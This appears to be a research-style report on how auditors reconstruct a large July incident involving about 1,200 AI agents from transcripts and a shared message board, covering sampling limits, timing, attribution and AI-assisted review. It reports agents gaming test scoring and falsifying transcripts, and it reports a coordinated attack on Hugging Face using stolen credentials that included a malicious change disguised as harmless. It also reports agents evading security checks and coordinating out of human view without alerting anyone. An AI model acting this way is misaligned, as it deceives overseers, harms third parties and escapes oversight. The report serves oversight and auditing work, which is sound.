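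Both figures describe only the main board during one week in July. The check would miss an agent that read messages without posting any, or one that used only another channel. Agents had been using improvised boards since May, so coverage could be high for that week but very low for the whole episode.

### What the larger set revealed

Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or perhaps several from a single parent. The first visit showed that this was wrong. By the end of the second, the investigators had sorted the board's messages into basic types and knew that agents had names and told one another to hold or go ahead. But they couldn't tell whether these orders had any effect or were play-acting, and they weren't sure that each name always belonged to the same agent.

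With the larger set, the investigators could trace nearly any message to its writer and look up what that agent was doing at the time. They found that a name usually belonged to one agent. They could also follow an idea from the agent that proposed it to the agents that tried it and reported back. They discovered the main joint projects, most of which aimed to fool the test's scoring, only on this third visit. Greenblatt adds that they understood many of these matters decently only on the last day of that visit.

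By the third visit, the investigators had other advantages besides better coverage. OpenAI had raised the limit on how much text the analysis agents could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million. The investigators had also built better tools and had known the material for more than two weeks. With these advantages, they might have made some of their discoveries in the smaller set. But they could not have followed a project from agent to agent without the transcripts of the agents that had worked on it, however much computing power they had.

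### The chance of missing a rare behaviour

Even with complete records, auditors who want to read for themselves will have to read a sample. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of all transcripts, and an auditor reads *n* of them, chosen at random. Each transcript has a probability of 1 − *p* of not containing the behaviour, so

*chance of missing the behaviour altogether = (1 − p)ⁿ*

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, has to fall to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. The table gives exact values, with reading times based on a million tokens per transcript.

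| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | Transcripts to read for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Years for one full-time reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 79 |

The sample size in the last row is larger than the whole July set. The formula assumes a very large collection. A small one requires a somewhat smaller sample, because each transcript the auditor reads leaves fewer unread. Among 1,300 transcripts, a behaviour with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would occur in about one. To have a 95% chance of finding that transcript, the auditor would have to read 95% of the set, or 1,235 transcripts.

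All of this assumes that readers notice every case. A rough estimate for a single annotator looking for hard-to-find faults is that they notice only 38% of cases. At that rate, an auditor would need to read about 790 transcripts instead of 299 to see a 1-in-100 behaviour. The auditor may still find only one example, which can prove that the behaviour exists but is little evidence of how common it is or what caused it.

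An auditor who reads *n* random transcripts and finds no example of a behaviour can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than about 3 ÷ *n* of all the transcripts. On the first visit, the investigators often scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts for a given behaviour. If 30 random transcripts showed no sign of it, the behaviour could still occur in almost one transcript in ten, or more than 100 of the final set.

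Searching every record matters most for claims that something never happened. If three agents had considered telling a human about the attack, the investigators would have had a 48% chance of seeing none of them in a random sample of 285 transcripts. If six had, the chance would have been 23%. The investigators could claim that no agent told a human only because they had searched every transcript they had, and their confidence in that claim still depended on their confidence in their classifier.

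### Why samples break up exchanges between agents

When behaviour involves two agents, the auditor needs both of their transcripts to see what each was doing and why. If the auditor has a random fraction *f* of all transcripts, the chance of having any particular one is *f*, and the chance of having both is *f*². If a request or a discovery passes through a chain of *k* agents, the chance of having every transcript is *fᵏ*.

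| Share of transcripts in hand | Both sides of an exchange | Chain of 3 agents | Chain of 5 agents | Chain of 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.2% | less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 93% | 86% | 80% | 70% | 48% |

A 30% sample would show fairly well what individual agents did, but it would contain fewer than one in ten of their exchanges in full. The last row uses the share of messages that the investigators traced to an exact action in the final set. If each step in a ten-agent chain has a 93% chance of being in the records, more than half of such chains will have at least one gap.

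Half-visible exchanges may cause more trouble than missing ones. With 30% of the transcripts, an auditor would have exactly one side of 42% of exchanges and neither side of 49%. One side is enough to suggest an explanation, and the auditor may not realise that the other transcript would have contradicted it.

A copy of the message board preserves what agents wrote to one another even when their transcripts are missing, but it doesn't contain their reasoning or most of their actions. On 13 July, for example, an agent introduced a way of signing messages to prove who wrote them. The investigators had the signed messages and several transcripts in which other agents checked the signatures. They did not locate the agent that introduced the method, because its transcript was not in the earlier set and they had no time to follow this up in the larger one.

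OpenAI did not choose the 285 transcripts at random, so the 9% figure does not apply to them. A search for signs of intrusion tends to return agents that attacked Hugging Face together, so the set may have held more than 9% of the exchanges between attackers. It probably held much less of the work on fooling the scoring, because its 180 or so agents from the board were about 15% of the total, and a random 15% would contain both sides of only about 2% of exchanges.

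Selecting transcripts for signs of intrusion also biases the overall picture. If an auditor picks those that mention hacking, nearly all the agents in them will seem to be hackers. In the final set, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack, and many of those had spent days on other projects before that.

An auditor who can read only 30% of the transcripts would do better to choose whole groups of agents that worked together. A sample of 30% of the groups also contains 30% of the chains that stay within a single group, however long those chains are. But the auditor has to know the groups beforehand, and in July the investigators could identify them only after they had nearly all the transcripts. Agents also moved between projects, so any division into groups would have cut through some chains.

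A random sample can also leave out an agent that matters more than the rest. For much of the week, a single coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board. A random sample of 30% of the transcripts would have a 70% chance of missing that agent's transcript. The auditor would then see many agents carrying out its assignments but have no record of why it gave them.

### What samples do well

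Samples are good at measuring common behaviour. The investigators needed only 10 to 30 transcripts to see that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended. If half of all agents do something, a random sample of ten has about a one in a thousand chance of including no example.

The investigators also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the true share could be between 15% and about 50%, but even 15% would mean that one agent had influenced a large part of the board. The investigators needed transcripts from outside the sample to make this estimate, because an assignment might have passed through several other agents before reaching a sampled one.

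Sampling can also show whether a large body of records is worth reading. The part of the server used as the main board contained about 20 million files and directories, of which 18.8 million had names that did not begin with "zz". With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators examined these and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. From a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimated that more than 90% were by-products of agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks.

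A sample could not rule out some hidden messages among so many entries. If an auditor drew 1,000 at random and found no messages, up to 0.3% of the 18.8 million, or about 56,000, could still be messages. That is nearly as many as the investigators identified on the whole board. A better reason to think that few were hidden there is that agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Agents used "zz" for this reason, and a message without it would have appeared far down the list, where other agents were unlikely to see it.

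The tracing check is probably the most useful sample, and it took far less work than reading the transcripts. It used only 100 random messages, though each had to be compared with the entire set of transcripts. An auditor of a different incident could start from another independent record, such as a server's request log, and try to find the agent behind each of 100 random entries. If many entries can't be matched to an agent, the auditor knows to ask for more transcripts before trying to explain what the agents were doing.

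## Reconstructing what agents did together

An auditor who had read every relevant transcript could still misunderstand what happened. In July, one agent agreed to shut down its own target program, which it had to attack to pass its test, even though it would almost certainly fail if the program didn't come back. Other agents had built easier versions of the target programs and hoped the system would load one after a shutdown, and they needed somebody to test this. The agent already expected to fail, so it risked little by agreeing. Without this context, its decision looks like a malfunction.

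### How many connections there could be

Each of *n* agents has *n* − 1 possible partners. Adding these up counts every pair twice, so

*possible pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2*

The roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board form about 719,400 pairs and 287 million groups of three. Doubling the number of agents would roughly double the number of transcripts but quadruple the number of pairs.

Most of these pairs never had any contact. Wijk and colleagues identified 24,778 messages addressed to a particular agent. Even if each had linked a different pair, they would cover only 3.4% of the possible pairs. The investigators suspect that their search rule missed many such messages, but all 63,000 messages on the board would cover only about 9% of pairs under the same assumption. Agents ran at different times and mostly sought contact with others on the same task or project. They also couldn't follow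 everything on the board, where a plain list of the top-level entries took up 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July.

An auditor still has to find out which pairs of agents mattered, and the addressed messages aren't enough to show this. Any agent could read any message, so each of the 63,000 messages had 1,199 possible readers, for a total of about 76 million possible readings. Agents can also affect one another without a message, for instance when one changes a file that another relies on.

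To reconstruct what agents did together, an auditor puts events in order, matches messages to their writers and readers, works out what the messages mean, groups actions into projects, and infers what caused what. These steps overlap, because an auditor who learns what one word means may have to move a hundred messages from one project to another.

### Putting events in order

The July transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover the action times within the time and computing power available. Entries on the board had times, so the investigators knew when an agent had posted something but not when it had done most other things.

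They estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. Between two such moments, they spread the transcript's entries evenly:

*estimated time = earlier known time + (entries since then ÷ entries between the two known times) × time between them*

Suppose an agent sees that it is 10:00 and, 20 entries later, that it is 10:40. The formula puts the fifth entry at 10:10. But if the third entry was a command that ran for half an hour, the fifth entry was really made at about 10:32.

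To test the method, the investigators hid one known time at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds. Nine in ten errors were about a minute or less, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The remaining 0.2% is nearly 300 cases, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another known time close to it, while other stretches of transcript had none for a long way in either direction. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of these lay between known times, and the estimates for those ten were right to within a few minutes. That is reassuring, but ten good results are compatible with up to a quarter of all such estimates being badly wrong. The investigators expect small errors in most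 places, but errors of hours in some stretches with few known times and near the start or end of a run.

An error of hours in the estimated times can change which agent appears to have acted first, though it hardly affects a chart of a week's activity. The investigators credit one agent with the first widely discussed method of falsifying results in a transcript, on the afternoon of 9 July. At least three others seem to have falsified results somewhat earlier, but their methods did not spread, perhaps because they never published instructions that others could easily use. The investigators allow that the estimated times may be wrong, in which case some of these agents may have copied the one they seem to have preceded. One falsified result appeared to date from before the board existed, which the investigators attribute to an error in the records or in their own analysis.

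Small timing errors can matter too. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. To check whether it waited that long, an auditor would need times accurate to a few seconds, but the typical error is 12 seconds.

An auditor can work out the order of some events even if the timestamps are wrong. A reply comes after the message it answers, and an agent can't use a shared file before someone posts it. These links don't establish the order of unconnected events, such as two agents independently making the same discovery.

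### Matching messages to writers and readers

With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators rarely had trouble identifying a message's writer, but its readers were harder to identify. An agent that listed the board's contents could receive thousands of entries at once, most of which did not affect what it did next. The investigators therefore counted an agent as a reader only if it had responded to the message in some way.

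To do this at scale, the investigators had an AI model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, then matched the two lists. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, but the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. Some of the extra messages were duplicates. The investigators think more of them were messages that agents had tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long. An auditor using only the transcripts could therefore believe that an agent had warned others when no one had received the warning.

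Names helped tell agents apart, but agents often built their names from their task number, so those with the same task had similar names. For example, two agents that worked together were called 23619B and 23619E. Someone who confused them would read their exchange as one agent answering its own questions.

### Working out what messages mean

Agents wrote their messages as the names of folders, which had a limited length, so they compressed them heavily. This one gave an agent permission to shut down its target program:

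`zz/GO_CURRENT_OS1811_MARB_SACRIFICE__YES_if_you_accept_permadeath`

"GO" was the agents' word for permission. "OS1811" is probably the time, 18:11, since a message marked OS2113 dates from 21:13. "Permadeath" is a video game term for a character's permanent death, and here it meant that the agent might never get its target program back. An agent on the board used the ordinary word "CURRENT" as a name. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra identified MARB as the agent taking the risk, but the message alone could just as well mean that MARB was giving permission to CURRENT.

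An auditor who got this the wrong way round would think the wrong agent was in charge. Reading more of the board would help only if the other messages were clearer, and most were not. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents, however, often seemed to immediately understand messages that appeared to contain far too little information. The researchers suggest that the agents already shared a good deal of context because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. A human auditor doesn't share that context.

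The investigators took PHASEONE for a phase of a large project, which was a reasonable mistake. Two agents used the name, each followed by a different number. One had founded the board. The other, which the word usually referred to, had the same task, arrived about ten hours later and took over the founder's work. It then organised several of the largest projects, so its name often appeared in messages about them. The wrong reading fitted many of these messages quite well, which gives an auditor little reason to question it.

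Words like "owner", "hold" and "veto" were clear, but it was unclear whether agents obeyed them. The investigators checked case by case what agents did after receiving such a message. In one case, the rule clearly affected behaviour. A team had agreed that only one agent could replace a shared file, and the file disappeared while that agent was silent. A teammate had a copy, but it looked up how long the team had waited on an earlier occasion, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone. In other cases agents ignored holds, and some complained about it.

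### Projects and their coordinator

An auditor who knows what the messages mean can group them into projects. In one July project, agents tried to find out how the test's scorer worked. An agent could not learn this from its own submission, because it stopped running as soon as it submitted. On 9 July an agent called 49903 proposed that, before submitting, an agent could leave behind a script to alert the board when the scorer opened the agent's answer.

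Several agents near the end of their runs tried it, and a few succeeded. Then 49903 prepared its own script, decided that the risk of failing its task was too high, and deleted the script minutes before submitting. An analyst who read only its transcript might conclude that the idea came to nothing. Interest on the board faded for a while, but the second PHASEONE agent read the early reports and put a series of other agents in charge of further attempts. Attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, a volunteer with help from at least half a dozen agents got its script to report part of the command that started the scorer. The project had lasted about two days, and for much of that time the agent that thought of it was no longer running.

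The second PHASEONE agent coordinated roughly 10% of the board's assignments. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, though these figures are uncertain because they rest on two different ways of recognising an assignment. It divided work into areas, named an agent to lead each one, and left that agent to find others. It often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, whose job was to persuade agents nearing the end of their time to run experiments that might ruin their chances of passing.

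The coordinator also influenced agents it never addressed, because agents passed work on. Its work reached nine of the 30 agents in the random sample. An agent several steps down might have only the name of the agent directly above it. To find out where that agent's instructions came from, an auditor has to read every transcript up the chain, and may find that the purpose of the work changed along the way.

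Other agents, not this coordinator, led the attack on Hugging Face. The coordinator sent some assignments connected with the attack, mainly to check whether the company's servers also hosted the target programs, and seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when agents found no sign of this. An auditor who drew one organisation chart for the whole week, with this coordinator at the top, would therefore misidentify which agents led the week's most serious event.

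### Inferring cause

When two agents do the same thing one after the other, the second may have copied the first or had the same idea independently. Both happened with personal mailboxes on the board, and only the agents' transcripts show which agent did which. An agent created the first clear mailbox on the evening of 9 July and announced it to everyone, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one. Its reasoning suggests that it had the idea independently, although from the board alone the idea seems to have spread. It was annoyed by the number of entries on the board and thought it was introducing a new convention. Some hours after that, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox and decided to copy it.

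Timing can suggest a cause without proving it. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned the others to stop a dangerous experiment because the volunteers had all gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and that no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. It would be quite a coincidence for the highest count to fall right before the warning, but the investigators did not have time to check the transcripts to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

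Analysts can also easily overestimate the importance of orders. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the hour when it gained the most participants, and found that only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. The investigators could not check this carefully. If it is roughly right, most agents joined because they learned of the attack and thought it looked useful, and removing the agents that gave orders might not have kept them out.

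### Research on finding the responsible agent

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a team of agents fails at a task and someone has to identify the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* attributes the failure to the earliest decisive error, meaning a step where the team would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly and the rest of the run had followed from that correction.

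Three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that were answering questions about the real world, for example by searching the web. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure, although the longest log had only 130 steps. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they did not always agree when they voted on one another's doubtful cases.

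The researchers then tested whether an AI model could find the same answers. It named the agent most accurately when it received the whole log at once, and the step most accurately when it went through the log one step at a time. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and was close to zero for the exact step in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

More recent methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films, a second agent overlooks an entry in it, and the team answers "five" instead of "six". Tracing the map back from the wrong answer leads to the second agent's comparison and shows that the retrieved table was correct. The table below gives results on the same 184 failures. The 2025 figures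 are averages over several conditions, so the comparison between years is approximate.

| Method | Model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once (2025) | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time (2025) | GPT-4o | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once (2026) | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| One step at a time (2026) | GLM-5.2 | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| DeFA (2026) | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

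Most of the improvement in finding the step seems to come from mapping the connections, since a newer model using the old methods improves much less. The advantage is small if it is enough to get within three steps of the right one. DeFA did so in 71.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the same model reading the whole log at once. An auditor who reads the surrounding steps anyway might not notice the difference.

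On a newer test, in which researchers deliberately introduce the errors, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of cases. The simplest method reached 69.7%, so this test is probably easier. Natural errors may be less conspicuous. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the step that causes a failure can look plausible at first because its consequences appear only later. The paper also reports that an AI model's internal representation of such a step differs little from its representations of the other steps.

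Some of the low scores may be due to how the answers were scored. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, which keeps its experts' disagreements, finds that models do well when they answer several times and researchers compare those answers with the full range of expert views. But an auditor would then have a list of defensible explanations and would still have to choose one to assign responsibility.

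The definition of a decisive error fits an incident like July's poorly, because it assumes that agents take turns and that the team fails at a single task. In July, hundreds of agents acted at once, and the harm came from what they did on the way to their goal. There may also have been no decisive step, because with so many similar agents, undoing any single action might have changed very little. If the founder of the main board had never posted, the agents would probably have used another board that already existed.

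### Four reasonable steps and a harmful result

Sometimes too many steps are decisive. Suppose a company has four agents doing maintenance on its customer database. The night before, the company made a backup, and it also took a temporary snapshot in case the maintenance went wrong.

| Time | Agent and task | What it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | A, speed up the database | These customers have ordered nothing for two years | Moves their records to an archive |
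| 13:20 | B, cut storage costs | Everything in the archive is also in last night's backup | Deletes the archive |
| 13:25 | C, renew the backup | The new backup matches the database exactly | Replaces the old backup |
| 14:00 | D, finish the maintenance | The database and the backup match | Deletes the temporary snapshot |

The old customers' records are gone. Every check was sensible and passed, and each agent described its work truthfully. An auditor who read the four transcripts separately would find nothing wrong in any of them.

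If any one agent had acted differently, the records would have survived, so all four steps are decisive errors. If only the earliest one counts, the blame falls on A, whose step was the most harmless. The loss also depended on the order of the steps, and only two of the 24 possible orders lead to it. For example, if C had renewed the backup before B looked at it, B would have found no copy of the archived records there and would have kept the records.

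If the auditor has to estimate the times and puts C's step ten minutes too early, B will seem to have claimed to find the records in a backup that no longer contained them. B then looks careless or dishonest only because of a timing error that would be unremarkable in a part of a transcript with few events.

In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each agent had a good reason to check often for room, but they had no other way to coordinate, and together they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

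### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes, while trading programs from many firms reacted to one another. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission was one of the two regulators that investigated. Chilton (2010), a member of the commission, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Traders had been nervous all day because of economic news from Europe. Then one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, and the disruption spread to other markets.

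According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Under this rule, it would sell little when trading was thin, but it would sell faster when programs rapidly traded the same contracts among themselves, because that raises volume without bringing in new buyers. One of the regulators' lessons, reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), was that high volume does not reliably indicate a liquid market, one where sellers can easily find buyers.

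The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They took nearly five months to explain a few minutes of trading, and their explanation was disputed. The operator of the exchange where the contracts traded objected to the emphasis on that one seller. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 report had not mentioned, with manipulating the market by placing orders he did not intend to fill, and said that this had contributed to the crash. The crash is therefore not a pure case of harm without deception, although the regulators' main explanation in 2010 did not depend on deception.

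The comparison with AI agents is imperfect, and not all the differences made the regulators' task easier. The regulators had much better data. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that they analysed trades in over 19 billion shares, and the best prices on offer for more than 7,800 securities at every exchange for every millisecond of the day. These were numbers in standard formats, which a computer can sort without interpreting them. Timing was still a problem. ForexLive (2010) describes more than five minutes in which the New York Stock Exchange published its prices for 1,665 securities with delays of 5 to 20 seconds or more. The regulators could also talk to the people behind the programs, and ThinkAdvisor (2010) quotes the head of the other regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, praising staff for doing so.

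The five months are also a poor measure of how long the reconstruction had to take. The preliminary report came after twelve days, twice as long as the July investigators spent at OpenAI, and preparing a formal report involves more than establishing the facts. More importantly, trading programs don't record why they act, whereas the July investigators had reasoning from every agent whose transcript they received.

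### Similar agents and written reasons

Copies of one model often behave alike, which could make a large group much easier to understand than its size suggests. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When it asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Nearly all the agents in the July attack were also copies of one model, and their tasks were similar. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. An auditor might be able to explain that with a few well-understood cases and a reliable count, instead of explaining each agent separately.

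The agents also had to explain things to one another. Newcomers kept joining complicated projects partway through, as an auditor does, and other agents wrote summaries for them. The founder of the board left its successor a file of findings and unfinished work. Agents that developed a new technique often posted instructions with it. The resulting record is probably much more candid than one a human team would have left after a week of breaking rules.

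This should shorten the work considerably, but some of the shortcuts are risky. Similar behaviour makes it harder to tell copying from coincidence, as with the mailboxes. It also makes an auditor more likely to overlook the few agents that behaved differently. One agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way into the company's servers. A summary of typical behaviour would leave that agent out. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use, where they have different histories and come from different developers.

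The reasons agents write down can also be sincere but wrong. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents received conflicting instructions for the same piece of software, and each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Anyone who read only one transcript would have found an account of an attack by hostile agents, when the conflicting instructions were the real cause. In a milder case, the agent that founded the July message board saw others begin posting and apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, not fully realising that they had got the idea from its own messages.

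## Using AI to read the records

The main answer to the problem of volume is to have AI models read the logs, and they are fast enough to do it. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI let their analysis agents process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in just over three minutes, whereas one person would need 34 years. Even at the original limit of 40 million, which rose to 180 million on the second visit, reading them all would have taken about half an hour.

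The investigators still had to read what their analysis agents wrote and decide whether to believe it, and they could do this no faster than anyone else.

### How the investigators delegated the reading

Wijk and colleagues did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model. Its safeguards against hacking interfered at first because the transcripts contained so much hacking, so OpenAI supplied a version without those safeguards. Most of the transcripts were too long to fit in the model's context window, so it read them one window at a time. Each of the twelve classifier sweeps went roughly as follows.

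1. For every context window, the model listed the entries that best showed one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It explained each entry, put it in a subcategory, and rated its importance from 1 to 5 with a reason for the rating.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It looked up some of the transcripts they came from, and sometimes told a sub-agent to read one in full and answer questions about it.
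3. The analysis agent wrote one or more documents on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.
4. The investigators read the documents and spot-checked claims against the original transcripts and messages.

Analysis agents often directed many sub-agents, some of which had sub-agents of their own. AI also helped design the work, including the scale for rating importance. In a separate analysis, an agent listed 56 kinds of work on the message board, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages into them. The investigators did this analysis at the last minute and had no chance to check how much surrounding context Terra received with each message.

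The analysis used an estimated $400,000 worth of credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Paying people $100 an hour to read the transcripts once would have cost about 17 times as much, and the models read them at least a dozen times. Cost would therefore rarely stop a large company from having AI read the records of a serious incident. It could matter more for routine audits, since checking a million ordinary runs at $300 per transcript would cost $300 million, though having shorter transcripts and reading them fewer times would reduce this a lot.

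### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the errors were simple. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of one figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

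An invented difference is fairly easy to disprove by checking the data. Omissions are harder to catch, because a figure with missing data can look complete and the reader has no particular passage to check. For example, the sweep for transcript tampering missed the falsified results in the transcript of the agent that founded the message board.

Results also depended on how a model interpreted its instructions. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of fooling the scorer. Both figures could be right under their own definitions, but they give rather different impressions of the agents.

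GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent did not clearly state in its summary that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the attacking agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

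A possible reason is that a transcript contains the agent's long justifications, while nobody in it speaks for the victim. Human readers can be misled in the same way. But the investigators used these summaries to choose their examples, so any sympathy for the agents in the summaries could affect the whole account. They worry that their examples make the agents seem too honest, or too impressive and well coordinated.

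Better prompts helped somewhat. Greenblatt says the team also tried to get the analysis agents to lay out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to check. This remained difficult, because the evidence and the analysis were hard to interpret without a lot of context. In one anecdote, an agent reluctantly agrees to take down its own target program. The analysis agent didn't make clear whether it had confirmed that this happened, and the investigators had already left OpenAI's offices when they added the story to their report.

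### The reading problem one level up

The sweeps shortened the transcripts but produced a lot of new text. If each transcript fills five context windows of 200,000 tokens, twelve sweeps over 1,300 transcripts involve 78,000 readings. If each reading returned one entry with a 100-word explanation, the results would total 7.8 million words, and one person would need about 14 working weeks to read them.

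This is why the investigators needed analysis agents to read the results of the sweeps, and even those agents' documents ran to more than a thousand pages. The investigators mostly lacked time to read and use the analysis of three sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures, and the evasion of automated security checks. These topics bore on two of the seven questions they had agreed to answer, those about collaboration and concealment. They learned about the joint projects in other ways, especially by tracing messages. For the security checks, they had to rely on examples from an earlier version of the sweep, which covered only 285 transcripts.

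Each layer of reading can also miss important entries. If a sweep catches 90% of them, an analysis agent passes on 90% of those, and a person notices 90% of what the agent passes on, the person notices only about 73% of the important entries. The true figures are unknown, and a person who reads the final document can't easily tell what an earlier layer left out.

Adding more layers doesn't solve this. As Greenblatt points out, a single analysis agent can take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and it may have trouble getting informative analysis from its own sub-agents. An agent that writes the final summary therefore has to trust reports on material it hasn't read, much as the investigators do.

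Reading the logs in pieces also makes connections harder to see. A sweep can flag a deceptive message within one context window, but it would flag nothing in the database example, where four individually sensible steps together destroyed the customer records. Somebody has to suspect that the steps are connected before a model can look for the connection.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain some bad behaviour. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 gives the auditor 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms.

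This classifier judges 95% of the transcripts correctly, but 85% of its flags are wrong. If each flag takes half an hour to check, one person needs more than seven working weeks to check them all. If each flag takes four hours because the person has to read other agents' transcripts, the work takes more than a year.

Better classifiers help a good deal. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes a system called Sauron that checks each claim against its source before using it. In one example, an agent updated a spending report and replied that the work was done. The report listed total Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data in the transcript added up to $1,832.48. Sauron retrieves both figures with short queries, without reading everything in between. A program compares exact values, and a second model judges claims that need interpretation. The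 second model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence its judgment.

The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one with a planted fault. It detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms in 2% of the clean runs. The next table applies these rates, and those from the earlier example, to 10,000 transcripts.

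| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | Flags at 90% caught, 5% false alarms | Share of flags that are real | Flags at 97% caught, 2% false alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% | 1,150 | 84% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 295 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 210 | 5% |

For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of the behaviour itself. That is hard with long transcripts because a sweep can raise a false alarm in any context window. If it wrongly flags 1% of windows, it will wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts with five windows and 22% of those with 25. Sauron's 2% might not hold for July's runs, which were far longer than its test runs. A typical run in a related test contained about 50 events.

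The July investigators' sweep for agents that considered alerting humans did better than any of these examples. Only three to six of its ten hits were genuine, but if each hit came from a different transcript, the sweep wrongly flagged about 0.3% to 0.5% of the 1,300 transcripts. The false alarms did little harm because ten hits are easy to check by hand. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 65 false alarms.

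An auditor cannot tell from the flagged transcripts how many cases the sweep missed, but can estimate the number by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. When the behaviour is rare, this takes a lot of reading. In the example with 585 flags, 9,415 transcripts remain unflagged, and ten of them are bad. A person who read 300 of these at random would have only about a one in four chance of seeing a bad one. Finding none would still be compatible with about 94 missed cases, more than the classifier caught. At a million tokens per transcript, reading the sample would take eight years.

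A second AI reader could remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 real flags and only about 25 of the 495 false ones. About three quarters of the remaining flags would then be real, but nine real flags would be lost. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first reader, which could happen when the same model is run twice, all 585 flags would remain, and the auditor might trust them more because two readers agreed.

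### Testing a reading tool

Auditors can measure these error rates beforehand if they have transcripts with known answers. Dubois and colleagues built their guide around Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* says that Scout can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Users write "scanners", which search for a pattern using either a simple program or an AI model.

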